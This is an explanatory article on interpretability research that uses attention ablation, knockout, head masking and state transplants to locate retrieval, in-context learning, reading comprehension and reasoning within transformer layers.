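# Which transformer layers carry retrieval, in-context learning, reading comprehension and reasoning: the evidence from ablating attention

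## What are attention layers, and which abilities are researchers trying to locate in them?

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most such models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017 in which text passes through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small model, has 26 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Each layer has an attention block, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, or small feed-forward network), which then processes each token on its own. Training sets the numerical weights in these blocks, but nobody assigns a layer its task. To find out where in the stack a model looks up a fact in its prompt or works through a sum, researchers ablate, or remove, attention or whole layers at a chosen depth and observe which abilities fail.

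### How a prompt passes through the stack

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" to illustrate how models connect one thing in a text with another. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and a lookup table gives each token a vector, called its embedding. In the 32-layer model Gaperon, studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each embedding holds 4,096 numbers.

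From here on every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, and each block adds its output to it. If $x_i^l$ is the vector with which position $i$ enters layer $l$, and we leave out the rescaling that precedes each block, then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_0^{\,l}, \dots, x_i^{\,l}), \qquad x_i^{\,l+1} = \tilde{x}_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l})$$

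*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives this scheme for the Llama family, whose design strongly influenced other open models such as Qwen and Mistral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Whatever layer 3 adds stays in the sum, so layer 20 can use it even if the layers between don't. Addition also makes ablation feasible, because deleting a block removes one term from the sum and the next layer still receives a vector of the right size. However, every later block then computes on a changed input.

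An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, three learned matrices turn a position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of position $i$ with the keys of all positions up to and including $i$, and converts the comparisons into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

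Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values under these weights, and the output matrix maps it back to the width of the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. A head can therefore put most of its weight on a token and still add almost nothing if that token's value vector is small.

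Both sums stop at $i$ because a causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. Each token can therefore attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example, the first "pie" can draw on "Ann" but not the reverse, and nothing in the first sentence can depend on the question that follows it.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens. If an experimenter removes attention from one layer, information stops moving between positions in that layer, but the MLP block still processes what each position already holds, separately from the others.

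After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position (here the closing question mark) into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only the final position can attend to the entire prompt. The vectors at other positions influence the answer only through later positions that attend to them.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

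A transformer answers a request in two phases, which Li, Wang and Chen (2026) describe from the standpoint of the hardware in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, and every layer stores each token's keys and values in the KV cache. The output at the final position gives the first token of the answer. During decode, the model advances one token per step, and each new token passes through all the layers. In each layer, the token's query is compared with the keys already in that layer's cache, and the layer then adds the token's own key and value. The stored entries for the prompt do not change while the answer grows.

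The cache takes up $2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$ bytes, for $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads of dimension $D$, $S$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number. The factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value for every token. A model like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, needs 320 KiB per token. For a prompt of 128K tokens, that is about 40 GiB, or 0.5 GiB per layer.

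Experimenters can ablate attention during either prefill or decode. Removing a layer's attention during prefill changes how the model represents the prompt in all the layers above. Removing it only during decode leaves the stored prompt intact but stops newly generated tokens from attending to it at that layer. The damage can be quite different, so a report that attention was removed from layer 20 is incomplete unless it names the phase.

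### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head must still distribute its attention when no token is relevant. Much of it goes to the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, explain that every later position can attend to the first token, so it is easily trained to serve as a sink. Barbero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80% of its attention to the first token in a typical prompt. They also studied a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that fires when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the first token, whose value vector is very small, and so leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged.

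Xiao and colleagues showed how much a model can depend on such a token. They ran Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book and measured its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Perplexity was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, but 5.40 with the book's first four tokens plus the latest 1,020. The meaning of those four tokens hardly mattered, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced them.

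Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep deep models from blending their tokens into an uninformative average, and that long-context learning depends on them. Sun and colleagues suppressed sinks during training and found no loss in language modeling. This weakens the claim that sinks are necessary, but their models learned to work without sinks from the start. A trained model that relies on its first token will still break if an ablation hides that token along with the passage under study, and the failure is then not evidence that the model needed the passage.

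### Two routes from a passage to the answer

A fact in the prompt can reach the final position directly, when that position attends to the tokens that state it. It can also be relayed, when a token in between attends to those tokens in one layer and the final position attends to the in-between token in a higher layer. A relay can have many stages, but it needs at least two layers because attention in a given layer can use only what the layers below have already written. Barbero and colleagues derive a bound on one token's influence on another that adds up the contributions of all paths through intermediate tokens.

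Models send information to the final position both directly and through intermediate tokens, sometimes within one short prompt. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave Gemma and Llama models a text in which three boxes contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, and two boxes then swap contents. A question asked what one of the boxes holds. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in a single detail and copied internal vectors from one run into the other, position by position and layer by layer. The object's name went directly from its first mention to the final position, while information about which boxes had swapped passed through several intermediate tokens.

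A word's effect can reach the final position almost entirely through intermediate tokens. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced the word "not" in questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" through the 48 layers of Gemma 3 12B. The direct path from "not" to the final position shifted the model's preference between the two answers by only 1.3%. The effect went first to tokens like "the capital of", most strongly in layers 8–11, and from there to the final position around layers 22–25. The proportions may differ for a fact in a passage, because this study traced a word in a question.

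Blocking only the direct route therefore reveals little about how much a model depends on a text. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of vision-language models, notes this limit in its own experiment, which stopped the answer position from attending to the question. Punctuation and other tokens between the two had already picked up the question's content and passed it on, so the experiment measured only what direct reading added. Similarly, a model that stops attending to a passage halfway through its layers may still use the passage's content, which by then is in the vectors of other tokens.

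### The four abilities and their tests

**Retrieval** means finding and reproducing something stated in the prompt. The usual test, the needle in a haystack, hides a sentence (the needle) in an unrelated text and asks the model about it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and hides the needle at ten different depths. One of its needles recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Because the surrounding text is unrelated to the needle and the model could not have known the answer from training, a correct reply must come from the prompt. Key-value retrieval is a simpler test in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values, and the model has to return the value for one key.

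An in-context learning prompt looks similar to a retrieval prompt, but the model has to extract the task from it. The prompt contains a few worked examples, such as sentences with their translations or reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", and ends with a new case. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the difference in Gemma 2 2B with tasks like naming a country's capital. They replaced the information flowing from the examples to the final position with information from other examples of the same task, and the model still answered correctly, whereas swapping the needle in a retrieval test would have changed the answer.

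Reading comprehension tests supply a passage and a question about it. In SQuAD, the best-known set, the passage is a paragraph from Wikipedia and the answer is a span of that paragraph. Long-document tests use reports, papers or whole books. The question rarely repeats the wording of the passage, so the model has to match meanings. If the subject is well known, the model may remember the answer instead of finding it in the passage. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by building their questions from recent news articles.

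The standard proxy for reasoning is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Multi-hop questions, such as those in the MuSiQue set, require the model to combine facts from different paragraphs. Models usually write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

These tests overlap, because solving a word problem also requires reading it. When Wu and colleagues disabled the retrieval heads of Mistral 7B (the heads that attend to the token the model is about to copy), its scores on the news questions fell by up to 23.1%, and its chain-of-thought performance on GSM8K and MuSiQue also dropped markedly. The model missed details of the problem and made them up. Disabling the heads made hardly any difference when the model answered without a chain of thought. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports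 that counting depends on retrieval heads in a similar way. As Qwen and Gemma models listed the items in a long prompt one by one, ablating selected retrieval heads raised the rate at which they missed the next item by 60 and 80 percentage points, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads in the same layers. A lower GSM8K score after an ablation may therefore mean that the model can no longer reason, or only that it can no longer retrieve the numbers from the problem.

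### What "located in a layer" could mean

The weakest claim is that the model loses the ability when the layer is removed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by deleting one layer at a time and rerunning key-value retrieval or GSM8K. Its conclusion that retrieval is "concentrated" in shallow components suggests a stronger claim. The model also needed the first four tokens of the book in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't mean its knowledge of the book was stored in them.

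A layer or set of connections may also be sufficient for an ability, meaning that the ability survives when the experimenter disables everything else of the same kind. Connections can be necessary without being sufficient. Earlier work had shown that in-context learning suffers without the connections that run from each example's input to its output and on to the final position. Bakalova and colleagues kept those connections and the link from the new case to the final position, and ablated the other links between positions. Gemma 2 2B retained at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on two others, capitalizing words and naming capitals, which also depended on links from earlier examples to later ones. Oh and Demberg came closer to showing sufficiency. With all but 38 of its 672 attention heads disabled, Gemma 2 9B answered the box questions with an accuracy of 0.89,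 compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of heads. Those heads were sufficient only with the residual stream left in place, and it may already have carried part of the information they used.

The strongest claim is that the layer performs the step, and supporting it requires an experiment on what the layer computes. Oh and Demberg replaced the attention pattern of one group of heads with the pattern from a prompt in which the answer was in a different place. The logit of the object at that place rose by 6.79. When the replacement pattern came from a prompt with other objects in the same places, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.26. Those heads appear to select where to read and not to carry the object itself. A layer can perform a step in this sense and still be dispensable if another layer can take over.

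For pruning and more efficient inference, researchers only need to know which parts of a model it can do without. In *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B to run its top eight layers without any prompt tokens except the first. This saved a quarter of the cache memory at 128K tokens and lowered the model's average benchmark score only from 51.4 to 51.2. Monitoring requires knowing more, because a safeguard that inspects a model's internal vectors must be placed at a layer where the information it is meant to catch is already present.

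## How is attention removed from a layer, and what does each method measure?

"Removing attention from layer 20" could mean deleting the layer, deleting its attention block but keeping the MLP, hiding a passage from every later token, hiding it from only the final position, or switching off a few heads. Authors do not always specify which they did. Song and colleagues describe pruning both layers and single heads but give no formula for either. To compare two such experiments, a reader needs to know which positions lost access to information, in which layers, and what the model received in place of the missing signal.

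### Skipping a layer or its attention block

The crudest ablation skips a whole layer $s$ by handing its input straight to the next one:

$$x_i^{s+1} := x_i^{s} \quad \text{for every position } i$$

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran math problems through the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B twice, once intact and once with layer $s$ skipped. They then compared what each later layer $l$ added to the residual stream in the two runs, where the bar marks the run with the skip:

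$$\frac{\lVert (x^{l+1}-x^{l})-(\bar{x}^{l+1}-\bar{x}^{l})\rVert}{\lVert x^{l+1}-x^{l}\rVert}$$

The ratio is 0 if layer $l$ adds exactly what it added before. The ratio shows which layers depend on layer $s$, but not whether the answer gets worse, so they measured the change in output probabilities separately.

Skipping a layer at every position combines two effects. At the final position, the layer no longer helps to predict the next token. At earlier positions, it no longer contributes to the vectors that later positions use through attention. Csordás and colleagues isolated the second effect by skipping the layer only up to a chosen position and measuring the effect only on the tokens after it. In this test, layers in the upper half of the model had hardly any effect, apart from a few at the very top, although skipping them at every position had changed the predictions considerably.

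A whole-layer skip also cannot tell attention from the MLP. To remove attention alone, the experimenter sets $\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} := x_i^{\,l}$, which leaves

$$x_i^{\,l+1} = x_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_i^{\,l})$$

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) removed the attention output from one layer at a time in four models translating between English and French. That layer's MLP block then receives an input without the attention output, so part of the damage may come from the MLP.

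Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, skipped the attention block in every layer from some layer $k$ to the top. From layer $k$ on, each position is processed independently, so the final position can use information from other tokens only if it received that information below $k$. This is a much harsher test than removing one layer's attention. A model might still work without any single attention block, because the neighboring layers read the same tokens, but fail when all the upper blocks are removed.

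Another method is to remove all layers from $k$ upward, so that the unembedding matrix is applied to $x_N^{k}$, the vector at the final position $N$ that would have been the input to layer $k$. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, shortened the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B this way, one layer at a time from the top. Csordás and colleagues made essentially the same measurement on an intact model with the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding matrix to intermediate vectors. Both methods show by which layer the answer is in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. The answer may be present earlier in some other form, and the upper layers may only translate it.

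Bick and colleagues then combined cutting with skipping. They kept the shortest model that still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the model answers with a letter. They tested it with each of its 18 layers removed in turn, putting each back before removing the next. Removing layer 16 or layer 17 ruined the MMLU score but hardly changed the scores on tests of factual knowledge. Shortening the model first makes such layers easier to find, because no layers remain above them to make up for the loss. But the result describes a model missing 14 layers, and the full model may have other ways to pick the letter.

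### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) modelled attention knockout on the way geneticists study a gene, by disabling it and observing what goes wrong. The paper examines how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a fact it has to recall from training. Attention knockout is used to find the layers in which information moves, whereas causal tracing, an earlier method, is used to find where information is stored. Causal tracing involves corrupting the input tokens and then restoring single internal vectors to see which ones bring back the right answer.

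In matrix form, the model adds the causal mask $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax, and knockout writes extra entries of minus infinity into it. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$ in layer $l$, Geva and colleagues set

$$M_{rc}^{\,l,h} := -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, the weight $a_{rc}$ is then zero in every head. All other tokens can still attend to $c$, and $r$ can still attend to everything else.

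Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to either the subject of a prompt ("Beats Music" in "Beats Music is owned by") or its other words. They did this in a window of neighboring layers, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J, and moved the window through the stack. They measured how far the probability of the right word fell on about 1,200 queries per model that the intact model had answered correctly. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in lower layers. The final position therefore seems to take in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject.

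Geva and colleagues block attention between two positions across a window of layers because, if they blocked it in only one layer, the information might already have passed between the positions in an earlier one. A wider window makes this less likely but locates the effect less precisely, since the damage could come from any layer inside it. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) used nine-layer windows for models of several sizes. Nine layers are 19% of the GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, but 37.5% of the smallest models in the later study, where the knockout did far more damage. Curves from models of different depth are therefore comparable only if the windows cover a similar share of the layers.

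Sia and colleagues extended the mask from a chosen layer to the top of the model. Their prompts consisted of an instruction, several example translations and a new sentence. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the part of the prompt to be hidden, they changed the scores in every layer from $l$ upward to

$$q_i \cdot k_j + m(j,\mathbf{u}), \qquad m(j,\mathbf{u}) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if token } j \text{ is in } \mathbf{u} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

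and repeated the experiment for each $l$. When $l$ is near the top, the mask affects few layers and translation works normally. As $l$ moves down, the quality eventually collapses. The lowest $l$ at which it is still normal marks the depth by which the model has taken what it needs from the examples. A sliding window cannot supply this number. It gives the model access to the examples again above the window, and so tests whether reading them in those particular layers is necessary.

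Such a curve could also arise because the model no longer needs to attend to anything in the prompt above that depth. Sia and colleagues tested this by hiding the entire prompt, including the sentence to be translated, from layer $l$ upward, so that only the text the model had already generated stayed visible. The models needed access to the prompt as a whole up to much higher layers than they needed the examples, so the first curve does reflect something specific to the examples.

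### Which tokens the mask blocks

Geva and colleagues blocked attention only from the final position, so information could still reach it through the tokens in between. Above layer $l$, the mask of Sia and colleagues also blocks these indirect routes, because no token outside the examples can attend to the examples. The new sentence still keeps whatever information it took from them below $l$.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, examined the intermediate tokens on their own. They gave the 36-layer Qwen3-8B prompts like "Q: My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name? A:" and blocked attention from the surrounding words to the name. The final position could still attend to the name directly, but the model often failed to copy it exactly. For example, it wrote "George" where the prompt had "Orwell". Blocking attention only from the final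 position would not have revealed this dependence on the surrounding words.

The choice also matters in models without ordinary attention. Endy and colleagues studied Mamba, which carries information forward in a fixed-size state, but whose equations can be rewritten as a matrix of influences between pairs of tokens. An earlier study of Mamba had cut a token off from all later tokens. Endy and colleagues instead set single entries of the matrix to zero, so that only the final position lost access to the token and the result could be compared with the one for GPT-2.

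### Masking before or after the softmax

Attention knockout acts on the scores before the softmax. He and colleagues instead set the chosen weights to zero after it. Both operations stop a token from contributing, but they treat the remaining tokens differently. Let $B$ be the set of hidden tokens and $a_B$ the total weight that position $i$ gives them in the intact model. The head's output is then

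$$o_i^{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{1-a_B}\sum_{j \notin B} a_{ij}v_j, \qquad o_i^{\text{after}} = \sum_{j \notin B} a_{ij}v_j$$

Masking before the softmax redistributes the masked tokens' weight to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives the same relation, showing that a mask of minus infinity inside the softmax is equivalent to a mask of zeros and ones outside it, followed by renormalization.

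Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to an attention sink, 0.3 to the token it is meant to retrieve and 0.1 to another token. For simplicity, let their values be the single numbers 0, 10 and 2. The intact head outputs $0.6 \cdot 0 + 0.3 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot 2 = 3.2$.

| Operation | Weight of sink | Weight of target | Weight of other token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
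| Mask the target before the softmax | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.29 |
| Zero the target's weight after the softmax | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the target's value with a mean of 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Mask the sink before the softmax | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| Zero the sink's weight after the softmax | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

Masking the target before the softmax gives almost the same result as zeroing its weight afterwards, because most of the freed weight goes to the sink, whose value is 0. For the sink itself, zeroing the weight after the softmax changes nothing, but masking before the softmax multiplies the output by 2.5, even though the head has lost no information. An experimenter who masks the beginning of a prompt before the softmax may therefore see damage caused by the inflated weights of the other tokens.

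The method in the row with the mean measures the effect of removing only what distinguishes this target from the average one, because the head still receives a typical value from the target's position. The choice between zero and a mean affects how much damage an experiment measures, so which replacement is fairer matters when deciding what the damage proves.

Setting a token's value vector to zero has the same effect on the head's output as zeroing its weight after the softmax, because the product $a_{ij}v_j$ is zero in both cases. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced this operation as value zeroing. The method computes a layer's output for token $i$ with and without the value of token $j$, and uses the distance between the two outputs to measure how much $i$ depends on $j$ in that layer. Geva and colleagues wrote that value zeroing has the same blocking effect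 as their knockout. As the example shows, both methods remove the hidden token's contribution, but they differ in their effect on the contributions of the remaining tokens.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared masking the scores with zeroing the value on the first token in a robot-control model that uses attention. In all 15 starting situations, masking the scores changed the robot's final action less. At the output of the attention block, however, masking caused the larger disturbance on average, and later computation reversed the order. The smaller final change therefore can't be explained simply by the extra weight on the other tokens rebuilding the lost contribution. The size of the change at the ablated layer does not predict the size of the change in the result.

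*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) shows that whether the remaining weights are rescaled can change a study's result. The study measured how many tokens nine language models need to attend to. In every head and layer, and for every position, it kept only the $N$ tokens with the highest weights, and looked for the smallest $N$ that kept the model's prediction loss within a set tolerance. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 could reduce that number substantially. Part of the apparent need for more tokens therefore came from the weights no longer adding up to 1.

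He and colleagues zeroed weights after the softmax so that the model would not attend more to irrelevant tokens. This keeps the other weights unchanged only in the layer and at the position of the cut. Later layers compute new queries and keys from the altered vectors, so their attention can shift. In two of the five prompt templates, the final position attended far less to the name after the surrounding words could no longer attend to it. When He and colleagues restored the final position's attention to its original level, nearly all the answers again referred to the right person.

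### Switching off heads

The operations so far act on all heads of a layer together. To test a single head, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a gate $\xi_h$ in front of each head's output:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x) = \sum_{h} \xi_h \,\mathrm{head}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0,1\}$$

With $\xi_h = 0$, the head contributes a vector of zeros at every position. This removes all its links at once, including those unrelated to the ability under study.

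Michel and colleagues switched off each of the 96 encoder heads in a translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model", that is, while the other heads remain in place. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with those whose gates least affected the loss, the model could lose about 20% of its heads before its performance fell sharply. This suggests that heads that seem useless when removed alone may compensate for one another.

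Any model will break if it loses enough heads, so Wu and colleagues compared removing the top $K$ retrieval heads with removing $K$ random heads, for increasing values of $K$. The gap between the two performance curves measures how much more the model relies on the retrieval heads than on random ones. Removing heads takes further care in many newer models, where several heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen3-8B, 32 query heads share 8 sets, so erasing a stored value affects four heads, whereas closing a gate affects one.

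### Changing what earlier tokens hold

Another method leaves attention in place but changes the vectors it reads. In one version, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the vectors of all tokens before the current one at layer $k$ with noise, either by shuffling the numbers in each vector or by drawing a random vector and scaling it to the original length. The layers above then ran normally. If the model still answers correctly, it had already extracted most of what it needed from those tokens below layer $k$.

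In the other version, they froze the earlier tokens. If the current token is at position $n$,

$$x_i^{\,l} := x_i^{\,k} \quad \text{for all } i < n \text{ and all } l > k$$

Freezing keeps the earlier tokens' representations as they were at layer $k$, while the current token continues through all the layers and can still attend to them. This tests whether the earlier tokens need more processing, not whether the model still attends to them. On questions about capital cities, three 32-layer models tolerated freezing from about the middle of the stack, but tolerated noise only in roughly the top 30% of layers. The layers in between apparently still attend to the earlier tokens, even though those tokens need no further processing.

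Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector with the average vector at that layer over many texts, instead of with noise. They repeated this for every token and layer to find the deepest layer at which the model still used each word of a problem.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that altering a token's vector, unlike zeroing its value, also changes its key, so other tokens may attend to that position more or less than before. Noise can therefore do harm by attracting attention as well as by carrying no information. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) instead left the values alone and replaced the matrix of attention weights with a constant one. Information still flows between tokens, but the text no longer determines where it flows.

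A transplant replaces the original information with other meaningful information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked three models "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors of "Italy" with those of "France" from another prompt. They paired only countries with the same number of tokens, so that the positions matched. The models answered "Paris" when the vectors were replaced below a certain layer, and "Rome" when they were replaced in the top third of layers. "Paris" is stronger evidence than a wrong answer after an ablation, because a model that was only disrupted would be unlikely to name the capital of the transplanted country. "Rome" shows that the final position had already received the information about Italy before the replacement, but doesn't show in which layer it did.

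He et al. combined transplants with masking to test whether a window of layers is sufficient for copying a name. They first ran the prompt up to the start of the window and saved the vector at the name's position. In a second run, they supplied that vector, let the final position attend to it only inside the window, and saved the final position's vector at the window's end. They then put that vector into a prompt with a different word in place of the name and let the model finish. If the model produced the right name, the final position must have obtained it inside the window. Throughout, the surrounding words could not attend to the name. This kept the name from reaching the final position indirectly through those words, but it also removed help that the model normally gets from them.

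### The interventions compared

Each blind spot below applies even when the experiment works as intended.

| Intervention | Question it answers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a whole layer | Does the model need this layer, given all the others? | Does not separate attention from the MLP |
| Skip only the attention block | Does the model need tokens to exchange information in this layer? | The MLP in the same layer also receives a changed input |
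| Cut off all layers above a point | By which layer can the unembedding matrix decode the answer? | The answer may exist earlier in another form |
| Mask the context from layer $l$ upward | From which depth can the model stop attending to the context? | Other tokens may already hold the context's content |
| Mask the context in a sliding window | In which layers is attending to the context necessary? | Information can pass below or above the window, and the result depends on its width |
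| Cut single token-to-token links | Does this particular route matter? | Other routes may carry the same information |
| Mask heads | Does the model need these heads, given the rest? | Removes everything the heads do, and other heads may cover for them |
| Replace earlier tokens' states with noise | Does the model still need their content above layer $k$? | Noise can do damage of its own |
| Freeze earlier tokens' states at layer $k$ | Do they need further processing? | Does not show whether upper layers still read them |
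| Transplant a state from another prompt | Does the answer still depend on what this position holds? | Does not show which later layer reads it |

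## In which layers does a model look up a fact stated in its prompt?

In the models studied so far, the final position usually retrieves the requested fact in layers between the middle of the model and about 70% of the way up, and in one model also near the top. This lookup often relies on preparatory steps in lower layers, and the attention heads involved vary with the prompt. Much of the evidence concerns individual heads, because only a small minority of them take part in retrieval.

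### Heads that copy from the prompt

Wu and colleagues, who coined the term "retrieval head", scored every head on the needle-in-a-haystack test by how often it copies. A head $h$ copies a needle token if, at the step at which the model generates that token, the head gives its largest attention weight to the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that the head copies, then

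$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues scored each head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths and ten needle positions. In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only 3–6% of heads averaged above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head. Fewer than 5% scored above 0.5, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything.

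The score measures where a head attends, but the model might not use what the head reads, so Wu and colleagues tested this by masking heads. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test, whereas masking 50 random heads did much less harm. As they masked more retrieval heads, the models first left out details, such as the park in which to eat the sandwich, and later gave made-up answers. When the answers were made up, the remaining retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, the attention sink.

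The damage to Mistral 7B's answers about news articles was also specific to retrieval heads, since masking random heads made no significant difference. When Mistral answered without a chain of thought, masking retrieval heads hardly lowered its scores on some tests, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the needle experiment on newer models and found that 4–9% of heads qualified as retrieval heads. In OLMo-2 7B, masking all 87 reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00. In Qwen2.5 7B, masking 58 reduced it to 0.58. Masking the same number of random heads had no effect in either model. The needle was a random five-character password, and an answer counted only if all five characters were right, so a model could score zero while still retrieving part of the password.

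Bayram also found that disabling too few heads can hide their importance. In Qwen2.5 14B, zeroing the components that retrieval heads use to track long distances lowered accuracy by 0.045 when applied to 30% of these heads, by 0.585 at 50%, and by 0.975 at 100%.

Retrieval heads seem to form during pretraining. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the scores of a base model's heads and those of versions trained further for long texts or for chat. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this is little evidence about depth, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer and two models with retrieval heads in the same layers could still show a low correlation.

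Other components also affect how well these heads work. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compared models of equal size with either many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. The models with wide heads were better at retrieval from long texts. This advantage remained when the attention weights were frozen during long-text training, so the embeddings and MLP blocks must have adapted to support retrieval.

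### Gathering and aggregating

Bick and colleagues found that heads in two different layers work together to find the right token, a process that a high retrieval score does not explain. They were studying why state-space models such as Mamba match transformers on many knowledge tests but do worse on MMLU, whose questions have four answers labeled A to D.

Bick and colleagues removed layers from the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, starting at the top. Its knowledge scores declined steadily, but its MMLU accuracy stayed almost level until they removed layer 17, when it collapsed. They then removed heads from the top two layers of the 18-layer model, which still had layer 17. With only one head left in each of these layers, L16H22 (head 22 of layer 16) and L17H24, the model scored 66.32% on MMLU. It scored 24.36% without L16H22 and 25.59% without L17H24, about the same as guessing. Its average on six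 knowledge tests stayed near 39% in all three cases.

L16H22 is a gather head. At the line break that ends each answer option, it attends to the option's other tokens and condenses them into the line break's vector. L17H24 is an aggregate head. It attends from the final position to the four line breaks, most strongly to the one after the right answer, and so brings the corresponding letter to the position where the model produces its answer. To check this account, Bick and colleagues restricted the gather head to tokens within each option and the aggregate head to the line breaks, and MMLU accuracy did not change.

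This may explain why Wu and colleagues saw so little effect on MMLU. Their score requires a head to attend to the same token the model then generates. An aggregate head attends to a line break while the model generates a letter, so it would score zero on an MMLU prompt.

The shortened model's 18 layers must still hold a good deal of knowledge, since it did well on MMLU, and a model that could find the options but didn't know which was right would score 25%. It scored poorly on the six knowledge tests, but Bick and colleagues go too far in concluding from this contrast that MMLU mainly tests retrieval. The knowledge tests score the probability of whole answer texts, which a model without its upper 14 layers may be unable to estimate. Guessing on these tests would also average about 33%, so scores near 39% had little room to fall when the two heads were disabled.

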